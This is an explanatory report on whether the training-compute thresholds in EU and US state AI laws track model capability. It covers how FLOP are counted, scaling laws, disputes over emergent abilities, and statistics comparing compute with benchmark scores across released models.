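# Do regulatory thresholds for AI models track what the models can do?

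## What the thresholds count, and what capability means

Several governments now impose special duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, and most identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer adds up the operations its computers perform during training. If the total passes a figure in the law, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, the developer must report the model, assess its dangers or publish safety plans. Evaluators instead give the finished model problems to solve and see how well it does. People use both methods to find the most capable models, even though the two measure different things. The evidence on how well they agree is hard to interpret without knowing what the laws count and what lawmakers take the count to show.

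### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A language model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations per second and measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOPS the car's speed. The legal thresholds for AI models apply to the total. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take one chip some 640 years, or ten thousand chips a little over three weeks.

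Developers rarely have to tally the steps one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, give the usual shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

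One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 1/130 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher than the first model's, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, very different models can have similar totals.

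The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold, could therefore actually be at 1.17 × 10²⁵, just above it.

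Deciding which operations to count is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that no agreed standard exists, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's count is wider. *Recital 111* of the Act includes computing for all methods used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing behind all 100. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger "parent" model whose abilities it distilled into a smaller one. The count also excludes all computing after release, however long the model reasons about each answer.

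### Capability, tendency and risk

Evaluators instead try to measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when it is prompted well, has the right tools, and makes a full attempt at the task. The last condition matters because a model may decline a task that it could perform. A model's tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is what it tends to do, whether on request or unprompted. *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

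A model that could talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen has that capability even if its developer has trained it to refuse every such request. Whether it refuses is a tendency, which is separate from capability. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, whether they can get round the refusals, whether they have a laboratory, and how many people the result would harm. A developer can cut the risk sharply by adding safeguards or restricting access, without changing the model's capability.

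Training compute bears most directly on capability, but two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ completely in how readily they help a criminal. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* distinguishes technical performance, meaning how few errors a model makes in its predictions, from the ability to complete real tasks. As compute increases, technical performance improves smoothly, while the ability to complete real tasks improves less evenly, with occasional jumps.

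A rule-maker can set two kinds of threshold. An input threshold applies to something that goes into a model or surrounds it, such as training compute, money spent or number of users. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are closer to what worries people, and the large developers' own safety policies rely on them. But nobody can test a model until it has been built. A developer plans its computing budget in advance, so a compute threshold can impose duties before training begins, and an outsider may be able to check the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* bases much of its case for compute thresholds on these practical advantages, but recommends them only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

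### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but American states have since adopted its main figure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compared the three state laws and found their thresholds materially identical. All three were still law in late October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviewed them.

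| Law | Amount | Operations in the count | What follows from crossing | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶; more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Integer or floating-point operations in training | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations, cumulative: pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities"; notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
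| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations: original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in yearly revenue, also a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations in training | Much as in California, with 72 hours for incident reports | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
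| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for developers above $500 million in revenue | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

New York adopted this wording after amending an earlier version of its law. That version covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also used compute to decide which developers were large. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the compute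 test for large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations triggers the EU's presumption but does not reach the threshold in California, New York or Illinois. If both figures are meant to mark the frontier of AI, at least one is inaccurate. The larger difference, though, is in how each law uses its threshold.

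### A presumption: the EU Act

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out two ways a model can enter the EU category of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is a Commission decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The article uses compute only as evidence of capability. Under its second paragraph, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

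Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the bar rises whenever somebody builds a better model. The Commission accepts this in its guidelines and does not tie the term to any fixed level. The 10²⁵ threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number. As the best models improve and training budgets grow, more and more of the models above 10²⁵ will fall short of the most advanced.

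Recital 111 describes compute, the measure used for the current threshold, as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". But it says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Researchers can check empirically whether a threshold meets that standard.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Although the condition refers to capability, the guidelines point out that only compute can trigger it until the Commission adopts further benchmarks by delegated act (secondary legislation). This happens when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or when somebody modifies a model already in the category using enough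 additional compute. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run starts, when there is no model to test, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

The provider can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, one way to do this is to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts of those results if training is unfinished. The guidelines also strongly advise the provider to supply other relevant facts, such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples and the tools the model is likely to use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will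 also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, which is somewhat circular because the provider is arguing that compute gives a misleading picture of this model.

Alternatively, the provider can concede that the model has the capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. The guidelines rule out the most obvious argument for this, which is that the model has safeguards or will have them. Under the guidelines, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to mitigate. This fits awkwardly with Article 3, where risk includes the probability of harm, because good safeguards lower that probability. The guidelines make more sense if "systemic risk" is a label for models that need managing, not an estimate of the danger that remains after mitigation.

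Filing a challenge does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The first three concern inputs: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy. The fourth is the model's types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The fifth is closest to what an evaluator would assess, covering benchmarks, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks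 and access to tools. The last two concern reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model, and it also has the Commission consider the number of end-users. A very popular model could therefore end up in the same legal category as a very capable one. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

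The Commission also lets capability override the compute count at its lower threshold, as it does at the higher one. Under its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, while one trained with less than 10²³ FLOP does if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

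### A definition: California's SB 53

SB 53 allows neither a challenge like the one in Article 52 nor a designation like the one in Annex XIII. The California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year, quotes the definition of a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The law uses compute as the criterion itself, not as evidence of capability. A mediocre model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations therefore counts as a frontier model, while one that matched the world's best with 5 × 10²⁵ operations does not. Low benchmark scores would not exempt the mediocre model's developer from the transparency duties.

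Evidence on compute and capability matters to both the EU and California laws. The EU's presumption can be wrong about a particular model, so a single counterexample might win a case for one provider. California's law uses a definition, which can't be wrong in that way but can be a poor choice, depending on which models it covers and which it leaves out. A counterexample there is an argument for changing the statute, which only the legislature can do.

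Such an argument would belong in the yearly review. The department must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The law lists what the department must take into account: similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for a legal definition, but they don't include how well the test predicts capability. If the department followed the list closely, it would have good reason to keep counting operations.

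The American laws also address capability, but only once a model passes the compute threshold. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and assess catastrophic risk. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer's framework to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company above the state's compute threshold therefore sets its own capability thresholds. These laws do not require anyone to set them for a model below 10²⁶ operations.

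## Theory: why training compute should predict capability

The argument for using training compute to find capable models has two steps. First, more compute makes a language model better at predicting text, by an amount that researchers can forecast. Second, models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks, such as exam questions and programming. If both steps hold, a compute threshold picks out the most capable models. Researchers have strong evidence for the first step, but the link from prediction to other tasks is looser, and regulators depend on it more.

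### From compute to loss

While a language model trains, it gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2, for example, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

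Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted one formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

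The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs by reading positions and colours off a chart in the original paper, then refitted the formula. Rounding in the published figures explained much of the mismatch. The rest came from a software setting that had stopped the original fit too early, as the original team confirmed. Even before rounding, the original constants implied that large models should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own large model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is consistent with how Chinchilla was trained.

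To find the lowest loss that a budget can buy, one can combine the formula with the shortcut C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, a developer can add parameters only by cutting tokens. The best split is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point a small shift either way gains nothing. With the published constants, 10²⁵ FLOP is best spent on about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which gives:

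L = 1.69 + 0.070 + 0.085 ≈ 1.85

If the developer keeps to the best split, the sum of the two penalties shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or roughly C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute cuts that sum by 30%, from 0.155 to 0.109, and the loss falls to 1.80.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Lowest loss at 10²⁵ | Lowest loss at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
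| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 1.91 | 1.88 |

Going from the European threshold to the American one thus lowers the loss by only 0.05, or 0.03 with the corrected constants. On the published constants, the typical probability of the right next token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%. These small gains multiply over a long text, so the probability that the model gives to a whole 100-token passage typically rises about a hundredfold, or about 24-fold with the corrected constants.

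A regulator can use this to rank models by loss. If two developers use the same recipe and split their budgets well, the one that uses 10²⁶ FLOP will almost certainly have the model with the lower loss. But the figures don't show what that model can newly do, and even the predicted loss is uncertain. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the predictions from the two sets of constants differ by 0.07, which is more than the effect of ten times the compute. Both predictions are also long extrapolations. The largest budget in the original team's fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the EU threshold.

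Total compute also sets only the lowest loss a developer can reach, and many models end up well above it. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later spent the same compute budget on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. That gap is about as small as the one between the European and American thresholds, yet it accompanied a clear difference in ability between two models trained with the same compute.

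Ranking models by compute can even put them in the wrong order. In the European Commission's worked examples, the model with 600 million parameters used about 1.7 times as much compute as the one with 3.8 billion. If both had trained on the same kind of text, the corrected formula would predict a loss of 2.10 for the larger model and 2.27 for the smaller one, so the larger model would be better despite using less compute. The smaller model's loss may be even higher than the formula predicts, since *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models in extremely long training runs keep learning, but more slowly than scaling laws predict.

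A small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run, which gives developers a good reason to depart from the best split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow, because α and β are nearly equal.

### From loss to task scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with the same loss also have the same abilities. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and used twelve benchmarks to test copies saved during training. Copies with equal loss got roughly equal scores, whatever their size. On a set of trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was almost perfect, at −0.996. On MMLU it was −0.80, because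 scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Researchers often describe the link between loss and scores with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this formula:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep the curve is, and a and b set its floor and ceiling. A slightly lower loss doesn't change the score of a weak model, which is only guessing, and can add only a little to the score of a strong model, which already gets nearly everything right. In between, a small drop in loss can raise the score a lot. The difference in loss between models trained with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP is a few hundredths, which could therefore leave one ability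 unchanged and greatly improve another, depending on where the models are on each ability's curve.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, using about 1% of the compute of the two larger models whose scores they wanted to forecast. For each benchmark, they first predicted the loss from N and D, and then the accuracy from the loss. Their forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the average error was about four points. When they replaced N and D with total compute, the loss formula fitted the small models worse on every benchmark. They note that the same FLOP total can describe a well-split budget or a small model trained for very long. Meta used a similar two-stage method to forecast scores for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

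The best evidence for a direct link between compute and scores comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments. They found that if they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, a simple formula linked accuracy Q (adjusted for guessing) to compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

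Here A and α are new constants, with different values for each benchmark. The team fitted them on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of two percentage points across twelve benchmarks. This result undercuts any general claim that FLOP can't predict scores. But every model had the same basic design and was trained on one of two data mixtures, and the largest used less than 1/200 of the compute specified in the EU threshold.

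Forecasts are less reliable for individual tasks than for averages. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that a model's perplexity predicts its average error over many tasks, based on 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed that study's data and sorted its 46 tasks by the shape of their trends. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction partway, were very noisy, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump. The trends also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study and improved smoothly in another.

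The 39% refers to task trends in one set of fairly small models, not to how often compute ranks models correctly. Some of the irregularity may come from the tests. Bhagia and colleagues found that the tasks they predicted worst were often those whose results fluctuated most between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. Typical errors can also be small even where the trends vary in shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasts from S-shaped curves missed by 3.56 percentage points on average across 66 tasks, and a neural network trained to forecast the scores reduced this to 1.99. Compute may therefore track a broad average well and still mislead about a particular ability, which matters for laws meant to address specific risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

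In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scoring weakens the link between training compute and measured capability. On a benchmark of school science questions, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the wrong answers on offer, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further. To score, a model must give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on offer, and the probabilities of those wrong answers also change with scale.

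Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by predicting the loss on a task's correct answers instead of the final score. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this requires a closed set of answers. Helping somebody through months of laboratory work has no such set.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, it seemed that lawmakers could use theory to decide where to put a threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) listed dozens of abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, a legislature could put its threshold just below the jump.

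But the jumps came at different amounts of compute in different model families. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP on the same arithmetic test. On 14 other tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored close to chance, while a version of Google's PaLM scored above chance with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and design as possible reasons, and warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

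Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created most of the jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and scores only if all five are right. Its expected score is about p⁵. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase near the end. When the team gave GPT-3 models partial credit, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On one large benchmark collection, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps.

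This explains a good deal, but it is less reassuring for a regulator than it sounds, because a single wrong step in dangerous work may ruin the result, and then the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had also found that smoother measures improved before the jump but did not help predict when it would come.

Some jumps in performance also remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU with two continuous measures and still saw performance rise sharply only once the loss fell below about 2.2. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but leaves others.

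More recent work suggests that luck is part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 versions of a model with half a billion parameters, each with its final layers randomly scrambled in a different way, and retrained them on the same data. On MMLU, the versions split into those that learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and those that never did. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. Nearly all versions of a model three times as large learned the format. On this account, the chance that a training run picks up the ability rises smoothly with scale, while any single run either picks it up or doesn't.

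*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the mechanism behind emergent capabilities in small models. The researchers compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple test of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

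These experiments used models thousands of times smaller than those the laws cover, and the larger ones succeeded more reliably. Still, they show that two models trained with the same compute and recipe can differ in what they can do. If the same is true at the frontier, a compute threshold could at best mark the amount of compute at which an ability becomes likely.

### What the inference assumes

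Training data is perhaps the weakest point in the argument, because a FLOP count doesn't measure data quality. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that training data determined how a model's loss translated into task performance, while model size and even major changes of architecture usually had little effect on that relationship. When models are trained on different data, the one with the lower loss may not even be the better model. In one comparison by Lourie, Hu and Cho, the text the researchers used to measure loss determined which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task.

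Even with identical training data, models with the same loss may differ in capability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models outperformed smaller ones with the same loss, especially when losses were close to the lowest possible. This seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that size made no difference. The exception could matter for frontier models, which have little avoidable loss left.

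The developer must also have trained the model competently. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as how fast the model adjusts as it learns. They couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only four or 16 combinations at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. This problem seems to fade as models get larger. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor settings are therefore less likely to waste a very large model's compute, which helps the case for compute thresholds.

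Finally, the theory assumes that pretraining fixes a model's capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can substantially change the model's task scores without any change in pretraining compute. The EU and California counts include operations used in fine-tuning, but the scaling laws give no reason to think that a fine-tuning operation adds the same amount of capability as a pretraining operation.

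When developers keep data and methods roughly constant, as one company might across a family of models from the same year, more compute very probably means a more capable model overall. Comparisons between companies or years are weaker, because data and methods differ, and better methods let later developers get more from the same compute. The theory also doesn't identify 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or any other figure as dangerous, since the loss falls smoothly past all of them. To find a dangerous level, a regulator would need to measure how the dangerous ability itself changes with compute, and measure it again whenever the data or methods changed.

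## Statistics across released models: how well compute predicts test scores

Most scaling laws come from experiments in which one team trains many models in the same way, but a legal threshold applies to models from different companies and years. Researchers can test such a threshold more directly by comparing the training compute and test scores of released models. In these comparisons, compute predicts scores very well among models built with the same recipe, but only moderately well across all the models.

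### The fit within and between families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark results for 77 open models that had been through pretraining but not instruction tuning. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. A single general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, that factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

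S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's general score, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family (R² > 0.9). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average family had fewer than four models, and a straight line fits three or four steadily rising points quite easily.

The constants also differ between families, so the same number of operations corresponds to different levels of capability. Ruan and colleagues therefore compared families by their benchmark factor instead of by compute. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related compute directly to scores across model families. Ho, Denain and colleagues summarise Owen's finding as moderate predictability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

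The largest sample is in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The test was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation:

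ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, and the period and developer terms control for release date and company. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. For example, a score of 50% would rise to about 69%.

The whole equation explained 53% of the variation in scores, and compute alone accounted for 32%. Among ten major developers, compute's share was 45%. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. If a typical model with a certain amount of compute scores 50%, the less efficient model would score about 35% with the same amount, and the more efficient one about 65%. This 41-fold spread is wider than the gap between the European and American thresholds,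 which differ by a factor of ten. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold.

Some of this spread comes from the way the sample was built. Its 770 entries include many fine-tuned versions of the same models and trace back to 211 base models. When Mertens and colleagues couldn't find a version's own token count, they used the count for its base model, so any gain or loss from fine-tuning shows up as a difference in efficiency. The 95th percentile of compute in the sample is also 1,321 times the 5th, and most of the models are far smaller than those the laws cover. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, β fell to 0.47. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 61%, so a compute threshold would separate models less by score at the sizes where it applies.

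### How the fit changes with release date

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a fixed FLOP total corresponds to a higher score each year. Ho and colleagues measured this with a single capability score for 179 models, estimated from 38 benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the sample, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the team modelled the relationship as:

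S = k ln C + b

The constant k measures how much the score rises with compute, and b rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. They also found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised the score about as much as six times the compute would, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. At that rate, about 15 months from now a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP.

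Epoch AI sets ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 0.39 gain from ten times the compute is roughly ten points on that scale. Ho and colleagues also related their scores to a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. By that conversion, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about four times as long.

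The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a yearly gain of about twentyfold, and the full range across the three families runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over their whole sample, but all of it came between the first period (ending September 2023) and the second (ending June 2024), with no further gain in the third. A regulator who wanted to adjust a threshold for progress would have trouble choosing a rate.

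Release date also inflates the raw correlation between compute and test scores. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Its work on benchmarks notes that general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date. A correlation measured over several years therefore includes some of the gains from better methods. With Ho and colleagues' value of k, fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year, about half of the leading models' total gain of 0.55.

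### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

Mertens and colleagues attribute a much larger share of performance to compute, 80–90% at the frontier, and conclude that scale alone can account for the whole rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. But they put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, using outside estimates of its parameters and tokens. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models put it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about one sixtieth as much. With Epoch's figure and the same β, compute would explain only about 60% of the rise. Mertens and colleagues recognise that their figures for closed models are uncertain, but when they repeated the analysis without those models, compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier.

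Epoch estimates each model's training compute from the best information it can find. For Llama 3.1 405B, it calculated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the number of parameters and training tokens. For GPT-4, it estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and training time. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost by the rental price of chips. When it had nothing else, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute was known.

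Epoch AI found 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rated only nine of the estimates as high precision. It listed another 22 models that might have used that much. When it tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method wrongly placed two models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which used 6.3 × 10²⁴.

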